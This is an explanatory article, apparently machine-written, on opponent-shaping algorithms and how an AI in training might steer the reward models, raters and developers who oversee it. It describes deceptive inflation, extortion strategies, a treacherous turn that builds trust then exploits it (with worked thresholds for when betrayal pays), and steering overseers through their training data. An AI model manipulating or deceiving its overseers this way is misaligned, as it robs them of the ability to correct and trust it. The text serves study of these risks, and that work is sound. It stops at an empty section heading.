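# Opponent Shaping and the Manipulation of AI Overseers

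## What is opponent shaping, and who learns when an AI is overseen?

Opponent shaping studies learning agents that choose their actions partly to influence what other agents learn. It grew out of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI agents by trial and error in a shared environment. In standard methods, each agent treats the others as a fixed part of its surroundings. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes shaping algorithms as methods that assume the other players are learning too and try to influence how they learn. The "opponent" may be a rival, a partner or something in between.

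When an AI is trained, its overseers also learn. An overseer is anyone or anything that judges the AI and adjusts in response to its outputs. Overseers include the reward model (a network trained on human or AI judgements) that scores the outputs, the people who rate them, and the developers who revise the training after seeing the results. If the AI's outputs affect what an overseer learns, the AI could in principle get more reward by making the overseer easier to satisfy than by doing better work.

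### Why naive learners defect

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In most modern systems a neural network computes the policy, and the network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The agent receives a reward after acting, and its value is the total reward it can expect over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. It learns by gradient steps, which are small changes to the parameters in the direction that raises its value fastest.

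With two agents, each one's value depends on both sets of parameters. A naive learner ignores this complication. In the notation of Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, where θ¹ and θ² are the two agents' parameters, V¹ is the first agent's value and δ is the step size, the naive update is

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇θ¹ V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The first agent differentiates only with respect to θ¹ and treats θ² as a constant, although the second agent is updating θ² by the same rule.

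The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains the game using years in prison. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting saves a year whatever the other player does, yet two defectors serve two years each where two cooperators would serve one. A little algebra shows where the naive learner goes wrong. If the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's expected payoff in a single round is

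V¹ = 2q − p − 2

The player's own cooperation lowers its payoff by 1, and the other's cooperation raises it by 2. The naive gradient includes only the loss of 1, because q counts as a constant, so p falls at every step. The second player's q falls for the same reason. Each player loses twice as much from the other's learning as it gains from its own.

Cooperation can become worthwhile when the game is repeated and the players don't know which round will be the last. A player who remembers the previous round can reward cooperation. Tit-for-tat does this by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, and a patient player does best to cooperate against it. But reciprocity is hard to learn from scratch. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and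 started them at random values. They set the discount factor at 0.96, so a reward one round later counted for 96% as much. At that discount, cooperating against a player who reacts only to the last move is worthwhile only if it raises that player's chance of cooperating next time by more than about 52 percentage points. Random policies are rarely that responsive, so both agents learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. Over 50 training runs, the pairs averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

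In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, as naive learners in 20-round games, and these also settled on mutual defection. To avoid this outcome, Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA, an algorithm announced in OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017). LOLA adds a term to an agent's gradient that accounts for the agent's effect on the other's next update. A later method, M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), accounts for effects beyond the next update.

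### The RLHF loop

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its iterative form, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out in detail, has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. People mark which response in each pair they prefer.
3. Developers retrain the reward model to predict those preferences.
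4. They train the policy to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started, and go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of two points predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time.

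A reward model that has seen only the early policy's outputs becomes unreliable on the higher-scoring outputs that the policy produces later in training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed repeated retraining, called "iterated online RLHF", partly to get better data on those later outputs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and time-consuming, since every round needs new human labels. The repetition matters for opponent shaping because in a single pass the reward model stops learning before the policy starts, so the policy has no later update to influence.

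### Who learns, and when

The reward model learns from labelled pairs of responses and updates its weights once per round. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, each of four rounds collected labels on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of policy training, so the policy changed thousands of times for every change in the reward model. Some reward models never change. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, used an existing reward model and collected no new labels. *Laminar* (2025), a paper on training infrastructure, lists fixed rules and signals from the environment as other sources of reward. A policy can exploit errors in a program that checks answers to maths problems, but it can't shape the program, because the program doesn't learn.

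A human rater sees the responses on the screen and sometimes little else. It is harder to specify what a rater updates, but this may include their standards for a good answer or their trust in the system. Raters have no retraining schedule, so these may shift with any comparison. The 2022 assistant project showed its crowdworkers several snapshots of the model at once, from different points in training, so habits a rater picked up from one version could carry over to the next. Laboratory studies often leave out this human learner. Wolf and colleagues, following earlier work, replaced their raters with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model whose preferences stay fixed throughout.

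Developers mostly see aggregates, such as score curves, dataset statistics and benchmark results. They update the data, the reward and the training settings, usually between runs but sometimes during one. The *Rufus-Air* developers, for example, found that the chosen and rejected responses in one preference dataset both scored highly, and that another dataset had instructions too complex for the reward model to score consistently. During training, they also monitored scores on prompts from a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard v2. This check could detect a policy that had merely memorised its training prompts, but because a reward model also produced these scores, it was poorly suited to detecting one that had learned the judge's weaknesses.

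The developer is the slowest of the three learners, by far the most powerful, and the easiest to forget. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names three components of learning from preferences: the AI system, the source of feedback, and the proxy that models the feedback. These include the rater and the reward model, but not the developer, who decides what to do when those two disagree.

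### From games to oversight

The parts of a shaping game line up with the parts of oversight roughly as follows.

| In a shaping game | In oversight |
|---|---|
| The shaper | The AI in training |
| The other learner | The reward model, rater or developer |
| A move | An output that the overseer judges |
| The other learner's parameters | Reward-model weights, a rater's standards, a developer's choice of data and rewards |
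| The other learner's update | Retraining, a change of mind, a revised training run |
| The shaper's payoff | The reward the AI earns, before and after the update |

The fit is loose in places. Neither prisoner can rewrite the other, whereas developers set the AI's reward, choose its data and can return to an earlier version or stop. Game theory models unequal roles with the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower makes its best reply. But it isn't obvious who leads in RLHF. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the policy as leader, since the reward model retrains on whatever the policy produces. They derive a steering term, which is the part of the policy's gradient that comes from its effect on the reward model's next parameters. They also cite work that reverses the two roles. Calling the policy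 the leader describes the timing and doesn't mean that the AI holds the authority.

The overseer is also not trying to win. The follower in that model minimises its prediction error, and a developer wants the AI to do good work. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs themselves put the players in conflict. An AI that earns reward and an overseer who wants good work have conflicting interests only over the outputs that the overseer misjudges.

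The third and probably most serious difference is that an overseer often can't see its true payoff, whereas a player who loses a round of the prisoner's dilemma knows it and can learn from the loss. Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and colleagues studied raters who observe only part of what an AI did, and Emmons discusses this work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). One failure they describe is "deceptive inflation", where the AI's performance looks better than it is. The rater then gives rising scores to work that may be getting worse, and never sees the losses that would lead an exploited player to change strategy.

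*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) considers AI assistants that must learn what people want by interacting with them, and that may have reason to manipulate the feedback. Ward proposed having each assistant assume that all humans have similar goals, so that other people's behaviour becomes evidence worth observing undisturbed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this fix looked temporary at best, because once the assistant has learned all it can about the goal, it has no further reason to avoid manipulating people. The Cooperative AI Foundation article suggests studying M-FOS as a way to keep future agents from extorting humans, though the humans it discusses are fellow players, not supervisors. A LessWrong post, *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, connects opponent shaping to overseer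 manipulation most directly, treating an AI's manipulation of its human operators as opponent shaping between unequal learners.

### Two proposals about manipulation

The post works from Advantage Alignment, a simplified shaping method by Juan Duque and colleagues. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average action in the same situation. Ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the other player:

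A* = A(own, now) + β · γ · [discounted sum of A(own, past)] · A(other, now)

The added term reinforces actions that are good for the other player when the history has gone well for the agent, and discourages them when it has gone badly. The number β sets the term's weight, and γ is the discount factor.

The first proposal is to measure manipulation as an asymmetry in the power to shape. An agent's power to shape depends on β and on how accurately it models the other learner, and an experimenter could vary both. The post gives reasons to expect people to be the weaker side: an AI can build a richer model of a person than the person has of the AI, rehearse against it millions of times, and find patterns in a far longer record of past interactions. As evidence that an AI can exploit this advantage, the post cites a 2020 experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, who trained AI agents to steer a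 neural network that imitated human learners and found that the agents' strategies also worked on real people. The post's author knew of no test of an opponent-shaping algorithm on people, and suggests revisiting such experiments while increasing the asymmetry. One obstacle is that Advantage Alignment needs to observe the other player's rewards, and a rater's labels are a poor record of the rater's interests. Another is that asymmetry doesn't imply manipulation, since a good teacher understands a pupil better than the pupil understands the teacher. Measuring the asymmetry would be useful for estimating how much influence an AI could have, but it wouldn't show whether that influence does any harm.

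The second proposal concerns the "treacherous turn", the worry that an AI might behave well in training and defect once deployed. The post suggests this could be a single policy with a long horizon (γ close to 1), which first rewards a naive overseer to build trust and later exploits that trust. People usually describe the turn instead as deception, with a hidden plan behind the cooperative behavior. The post leaves the conditions for such a policy to future work.

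The payoff table suggests that a long horizon alone doesn't make betrayal worthwhile for the AI. Suppose the overseer cooperates until it notices a betrayal and then defects for good. By betraying, the AI gains 1 point a round until the overseer reacts and loses 1 point a round after that. With γ at 0.96, the AI comes out ahead only if the overseer takes at least 17 rounds to react. With γ at 0.99, the threshold rises to 69 rounds, because a more patient AI has more to lose from being caught. A patient AI therefore has reason to build trust, but it gains from betraying that trust only if the overseer learns slowly or can no longer respond.

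## How does one learning agent steer another?

LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, adds to the naive gradient a term for the agent's effect on the other player's learning. Foerster and colleagues derived that term by changing the objective. A LOLA agent maximises its value against the other player as that player will be after its next update:

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η · ∇θ² V²(θ¹, θ²)

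The superscripts on θ and V are player numbers, not powers. V² is the second player's value, and η is the size of the step that the first player expects the second player to take. Δθ² is the naive update from the previous section, made by the second player.

### The steering term

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion splits the new objective in two:

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (∇θ² V¹)ᵀ Δθ²

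The first part is what a naive learner maximises. The second part is the first player's gain from the other's expected movement. That movement depends on θ¹, because the direction in which the second player learns depends on how the first player behaves. Differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives the LOLA update:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇θ¹ V¹ + δ · η · (∇θ² V¹)ᵀ ∇θ¹∇θ² V²

The last term is the steering term. Apart from the first player's own step size δ, it has three factors:

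- ∇θ² V¹ is the first player's stake in the other's behaviour, meaning how much it gains or loses from each change in the other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues treated this factor as a constant when they differentiated.
- ∇θ¹∇θ² V² is its leverage, meaning how a change in its own behaviour alters the direction in which the other learns.
- η is how far the other player moves in one update.

Because the factors multiply, steering disappears if any of them is zero. This happens in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where the second player's payoff is V² = 2p − q − 2. Its gradient with respect to the second player's own cooperation q is −1 for any p. The first player has a large stake in q but no leverage over it, so a LOLA agent defects just as a naive one does. With a reward model whose weights never change, the third factor is zero instead.

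### A worked example

A game with one number per player shows the sizes involved. The first player chooses x, the second chooses y, and their payoffs are

V¹ = y − x²/2 and V² = xy − y²/2

The first player's payoff rises with y and falls as x moves away from zero. The second player's gradient is x − y, so it moves y towards x and settles at y = x.

A naive first player accounts only for its own cost, so its gradient is −x and it settles at x = 0, where both players earn nothing. For a LOLA player, the stake is 1 (each unit of y is worth one unit of payoff) and the leverage is 1 (each unit of x raises the other's gradient by one). If it expects the second player to learn with a step size of 0.5, the steering term adds 0.5 to its gradient, which becomes 0.5 − x, and it settles at x = 0.5. The second player follows to y = 0.5, and the first earns 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

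A player with full foresight would know that y ends up equal to x. It would maximise x − x²/2, choose x = 1 and earn 0.5. This is the game's Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a fixed strategy when the other player replies optimally. LOLA earns less because it counts only the other player's first update. With the same step size, a player looking two updates ahead would choose x = 0.75, and one looking three ahead would choose 0.875.

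| First player | x | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA, expects a step of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Full foresight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LOLA, expects a step of 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 |

Timon Willi and colleagues note in *COLA* (2022) that η is an assumed learning rate, which may differ from the real one. In the last row, a LOLA player wrongly expects the other to take huge steps, so it pushes x to 3 and does worse than a naive player.

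The second player gains wherever it is steered, but only because these payoffs happen to reward it for a high x. LOLA's steering term includes the other player's payoff only through its effect on that player's learning, so the same update can help or harm the player it steers. Subtracting 2x from V² makes a high x hurt the second player directly. The gradient of V² with respect to y is still x − y, so the second player learns exactly as before, and the LOLA player still chooses x = 0.5. The second player now ends with −0.875, whereas it would have ended with 0 against a naive partner.

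### LOLA in play

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the first player does have a way to influence the other's learning. If it becomes more likely to cooperate after the other cooperates, the other earns more by cooperating, and its gradient shifts toward cooperation. The first player benefits from this shift, so the steering term strengthens reciprocity. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Foerster and colleagues reported that LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat with 81% probability, compared with 21% for naive pairs. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, both better than the average for two naive learners.

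Predicting the other agent's next learning step isn't enough to produce cooperation. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), Letcher, Foerster and colleagues found that agents using an older method called LookAhead mostly defected. A LookAhead agent anticipates the other's next step but ignores its own influence on that step.

LOLA needs a lot of information, and in these experiments the agents could read each other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate the parameters from behaviour. They used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains a point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. LOLA agents with access to the parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated parameters, they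 did so about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from players who ignore colour.

The other weakness is that LOLA assumes the other player is naive, so two LOLA agents are wrong about each other. This mistake did little damage in the prisoner's dilemma but caused heavy losses in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither does, each loses 100. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that LOLA earned 0.94 a round against a naive learner by driving straight while the other swerved. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each. The pair's payoffs sum to zero unless they crash, so they must have crashed in about 86% of rounds.

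Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant" and built a simple game to isolate it. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push with forces x and y. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but both suffer when their forces don't cancel, so their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Naive riders settle where x + y = 1. Each LOLA rider pushes harder, expecting the other to give way. With a step size of 0.1 and an even start, the LOLA riders' forces add up to 4/3 and each ends with a loss of 0.44, compared with 0 for naive riders.

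Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, multiplies the steering term by a number between 0 and 1. The number shrinks when steering would pull too hard against the LookAhead direction and falls towards zero as the players near a resting point. They proved that the method converges to stable resting points when it starts close enough to them. It also learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA. *COLA* deals with the mistaken assumption more directly by learning mutually consistent update rules for the two players, but like Stable Opponent Shaping, it looks only one step ahead.

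### Steering over many updates

Extending LOLA's horizon means differentiating through one update after another, which quickly becomes noisy and expensive. It also requires knowing the other player's learning rule. M-FOS avoids both problems by treating the other's entire course of learning as a game in its own right. In this meta-game, each move is a whole episode of the original game, and the other player learns between moves. One move goes as follows:

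1. The shaper observes the meta-state, which consists of both players' policies in the last episode.
2. It takes a meta-action, which is its choice of policy for the next episode.
3. The two play the episode. The shaper's total payoff in it is the meta-reward.
4. The other player updates its policy by its own rule, which produces the next meta-state.

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, Lu and colleagues repeated this for 100 updates and added up the meta-rewards. A standard training algorithm then adjusted the shaper's meta-policy (its rule for choosing the next policy) to raise that sum, and the process restarted with new, randomly initialised players.

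The other player's learning rule comes in only at step 4, as one more unknown feature of the environment. The shaper doesn't need a formula for this rule, because it learns by trial and error which policies change the other player in ways that raise the shaper's reward. M-FOS did observe the other player's parameters in the prisoner's dilemma, where a policy consists of just five probabilities. In the Coin Game it saw only past play, and it still scored 44.26 against a naive learner's −24.62.

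M-FOS instead needs to train on thousands of complete learning histories, each with a fresh opponent. An AI facing one human overseer couldn't reset that person's learning, so it would need to practise on a stand-in, like the simulated learners in the experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan.

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which got −2.14, and −0.73 against LOLA, which got −2.09. LOLA averaged only −1.30 against a naive learner in the same tournament. Two M-FOS agents playing each other averaged −1.01 each, which is almost full cooperation. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways, using either PPO, a common gradient-based algorithm for reinforcement learning, or a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the most successful. The M-FOS scores above are the better of the two results for each opponent, and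 the paper's appendix gives the results separately.

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO: M-FOS, opponent | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm: M-FOS, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |

Both versions exploited the naive learner, but only the genetic algorithm version exploited LOLA. The PPO version ended up cooperating with LOLA instead. This shows that LOLA can be exploited, but a capable shaper may not find out how.

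Cooperation between two M-FOS agents also depended on how they were trained. Lu and colleagues first paired each agent with naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, because learning from scratch against each other is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point. In Chicken, the outcome also depended on which agent committed first. When M-FOS had to begin with a random policy, LOLA committed first to driving straight and earned 0.87, while M-FOS earned −0.94. When M-FOS could choose its opening policy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5.

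The shaper's objective matters at least as much as its method. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation article, M-FOS agents rewarded for the average payoff of all players steered every opponent tested into full mutual cooperation.

### Extortion

A learner trying to improve its own payoff can keep cooperating with a partner that takes most of the gains, even though always defecting would guarantee it at least −2 a round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, had already shown mathematically how this can happen. They discovered strategies that fix a ratio between the two players' gains over mutual defection, whatever the other player does. With a ratio above 1, such a strategy is extortion, because the other player does best by cooperating but the extortioner still takes the larger share.

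For the prison payoffs used here and a ratio of 3, their formula gives the following strategy. Gains are measured from −2, the payoff for mutual defection.

| Last round (extortioner, other) | Extortioner's gain | Other's gain | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × other's | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Cooperated, defected | −1 | 2 | −7 | 0.3 |
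| Defected, cooperated | 2 | −1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the extortioner's previous move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) plus a tenth of the fourth column. After mutual cooperation, for example, it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the added amounts must average zero, and so must the fourth column. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times the other player's, whatever strategy the other player uses. With a ratio of 1, the same construction can produce tit-for-tat.

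If the other player always defects, play settles into mutual defection and both get −2. If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in five rounds out of seven, so the other player averages −1.57 and the extortioner averages −0.71. The other player therefore gets 0.43 more per round by always cooperating than by always defecting, so a learner that climbs its own payoff gradient has reason to move towards cooperation. Press and Dyson didn't prove that every such learner ends up always cooperating, but all the ones they simulated did.

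Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS could learn extortion without being given the formula. They trained it against an opponent that saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps to find its best reply. M-FOS earned an average of −0.71, about what the strategy above earns from a fully cooperative partner, and the two players' payoffs fell close to a straight line.

Against a naive learner, M-FOS went further than extortion. It played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative enough, then alternated between defecting and a policy resembling extortion. M-FOS collected the full reward by defecting while the learner was still cooperating. The extortion-like policy gave the learner a reason to return to cooperation before it had learned to defect permanently. The learner adjusted too slowly to keep up, so its average reward fell to −2.14, below what it could have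 received by always defecting.

Changing policy in this way doesn't help in every game. In the x, y example, the second player's average y would follow the average x, while swings in x would only add to the penalty x²/2, so a steady x is best in the long run. The gains in the prisoner's dilemma came from the lag in the naive learner's response.

Press and Dyson described another way to steer a learner, in which a player chooses a strategy that sets the learner's average score to any value between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. By slowly switching among such strategies, the player could raise the learner's score whenever the learner's recent moves showed some arbitrary pattern, and so train it to produce that pattern, even if the pattern has nothing to do with the game.

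Extortion is vulnerable because it depends on the other player adapting. A player who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate, accepting a loss to force better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. Refusal works only if the extortioner is still learning, so the player who refuses is shaping the extortioner in return.

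### Longer games and a simpler rule

M-FOS uses two networks, one to choose a policy for each episode and another to play it. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network in a method called SHAPER. The network's memory carries over from one episode to the next, so it holds both what has happened in the current episode and how the other player has changed across episodes. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, SHAPER averaged −0.1 and the naive learner −2.8. Under these payoffs, no fixed strategy could average more than −0.5 against a player that replied optimally, because such a player would never accept less than −2. SHAPER did better because its opponent was still learning.

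Khan and colleagues also tested what the longer memory adds by stopping the other player's learning after two episodes, without any signal to the shaper. SHAPER changed its behaviour in response and earned −0.8, while a version whose memory they wiped between episodes earned −1.25. Freezing a learner protects it from further steering but also preserves whatever weaknesses it has at that moment.

The same researchers tested a larger gridworld version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and the mix they hold determines how they act when they meet. SHAPER scored 22.44 and its naive partner 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners trained together. SHAPER did this partly by taking most of the defect coins early on. This left mainly cooperate coins for its partner, which practised cooperating, was rewarded for it and learned to prefer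 it. SHAPER steered its partner by controlling what it could learn from, and an AI whose outputs become its overseer's training data has a similar kind of influence.

Results from the Coin Game need more caution. Khan and colleagues found that an experienced shaper could win by grabbing every coin before a new player reached it, which left the new player with almost nothing to learn from. A high score may therefore mean that the shaper blocked the other player's learning rather than steered it, which makes M-FOS's score of 44.26 harder to interpret. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that the other player can still learn against an experienced opponent that isn't a shaper.

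Unlike SHAPER, Advantage Alignment simplifies the steering term itself. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) assume that the other player chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their expected value. A shaper can then encourage an action by raising its expected value for the other player. If the other player has just done something helpful, treating it well raises the value of having helped, so it will help more often. The formula's added term therefore multiplies how well the agent has done so far by how good its action is for the other player.

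This rule needs no second derivatives and no simulated updates. Duque and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition on how the policies are parametrised, LOLA's steering term is also built from products of the two players' advantages. In the prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. The method also preserves any Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing theirs alone), so it avoids one of LOLA's faults. But unconditional mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, and the method would not push out two agents already stuck there.

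*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* gives the formula for larger groups, which adds one such product for each of the other players. Duque and colleagues tested the method in Commons Harvest, a game in which seven players with a limited view pick apples that stop growing back if the players strip a patch bare. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two players trained to over-harvest. The five copies scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may score lower. Garcia Segura and colleagues have since applied M-FOS's model-free approach to language models.

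## Would an AI learn to steer its overseers without being built to?

LOLA and M-FOS steer other learners because researchers gave them an objective that accounts for the other player's future updates. Ordinary language-model training has no such objective. For steering to arise anyway, the model must be able to influence how an overseer learns, and its training or its own goals must give it an incentive to do so. Experiments have shown the ability in simple games. The incentive depends on details of training that developers often choose for other reasons.

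### What a language model can do when trained to shape

Garcia Segura and colleagues built ShapeLLM, a method that trains a language model, the shaper, against a partner that keeps learning. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, and each move was a single token (a word or piece of a word), such as "C" for cooperate. A trial lasted five episodes of 20 rounds each. The partner, a naive learner, updated after every episode, using only that episode's rewards. The shaper updated once, at the end of the trial, using its total reward, so it got credit for early moves that changed how its partner played later. The shaper's prompt included a running count of each outcome since the trial began, but it never saw the partner's parameters.

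In their prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The other games were matching pennies (one player wins if two coins match, and the other wins if they differ), a version of Chicken, and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0.

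| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

The shaper results are averages over five random seeds. In the stag hunt, nine in ten naive pairs settled on hunting hare, while the shaper led both players to hunt stag. Its partner gained because the same outcome is best for both players.

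The prisoner's dilemma scores imply that the naive learner cooperated in nearly every round while the shaper defected in about 97% of them. Against a partner that replied optimally, no fixed strategy could average more than 3.67 in this version of the game. The shaper exceeded that limit in stages. Both models cooperated often at the start. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply and held it steady for a while, which kept the partner cooperating, before slowly reducing it almost to zero. It did about as well against partners that began by cooperating 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. However, these scores come from games played after training had stopped, so they don't show how long the naive learner would have kept cooperating.

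The shaper also had more information than its partner, which might have explained its success. To test this, the researchers paired two naive learners and gave one of them a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. The pair still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and came out about even in matching pennies. In Chicken the better-informed player seemed to gain, averaging 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but the opponent had started out inclined to swerve. When the researchers changed the opponent's action labels, which changed its starting behaviour, the better-informed player lost every time, 1.00 to 3.00. Extra observations alone therefore didn't produce shaping. However, this player's count restarted with each episode while the shaper's ran through the whole trial, so the control doesn't separate the effect of a longer memory from the effect of assigning credit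 over a longer period.

This evidence comes from one small model making one-token moves in games with two choices. An overseer reads whole answers, which gives a model far more ways to influence it but makes it harder to learn which of them worked. ShapeLLM is also designed to spread credit across the partner's updates, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model would learn to shape without that help.

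### Shaping without a shaping algorithm

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that shaping can emerge from ordinary reinforcement learning when the partners are varied enough. Their agents were small neural networks with a memory of the current episode, which was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point, mutual defection gave 0, and a lone defector got 2 while the other player lost 1. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent whose five probabilities of cooperating were random. The agent wasn't told what kind of opponent it faced, so it had to infer this from the play.

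The researchers used A2C, a standard training algorithm, and a method of their own called Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent learns to predict how a game will continue, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and shifts towards the actions that lead to more reward. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The researchers then took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed opponents. It learned to identify an opponent during an episode and move to the best reply. Its weights stayed the same throughout the episode, so this adaptation happened entirely in its memory, which researchers call in-context learning.
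2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: it led the frozen agent to cooperate on unfair terms.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each one's attempts to extort made the other more cooperative within an episode, and the weight updates then reinforced the cooperation.
4. They compared these results with the original mixed training, which puts all three pressures on an agent at once.

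The PPI agent received a reward of about 0.9 per round from extortion, and the A2C agent received about 1.25. The PPI agent got more than its partner but less than the reward of 1 for full cooperation. The third step was also less reliable with A2C, where some pairs began to cooperate and later fell back into mutual defection.

Cooperation disappeared when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed opponents. It also disappeared when they kept those opponents but gave each agent a description of whom it was playing. An agent with that description doesn't need to learn during the episode, so its partner has no learning to steer.

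Ordinary training was enough in the second step because the frozen agent adapted within the episode. The new agent's reward covered the whole episode, so early moves got credit for the cooperation they brought about later. M-FOS has to assign credit across many episodes because its partners learn by changing their weights. Language models also adapt in context, and one that revises its judgment as it reads a long exchange would be open to the same kind of influence. Still, the agents in this experiment were tiny networks, and the researchers chose the mix of partners that made the effect appear.

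### Credit has to span the overseer's update

Training rewards steering only if the reward that comes after the overseer's update counts towards the action that caused the update. Suppose an AI chooses an output for its influence on the overseer, at a cost of c in immediate reward. The overseer updates d steps later, and every step from then on earns the AI an extra g. With a discount factor γ, training credits that output with

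−c + g · γᵈ / (1 − γ)

If c is 1, g is 0.1 and γ is 0.96, the output has a net value of 0.66 when the overseer updates 10 steps later and −0.96 when the update is 100 steps later. The break-even point is about 22 steps. If the episode ends before the overseer updates, the second term is zero and only the loss c remains.

In standard RLHF, the second term vanishes. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that developers usually treat each response as a complete episode with an immediate reward. Developers retrain the reward model much later, and none of the reward earned after that is credited to the earlier response. The policy's outputs still influence the retraining, but training doesn't favour outputs for that influence, so any steering is a side effect.

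### Hidden incentives

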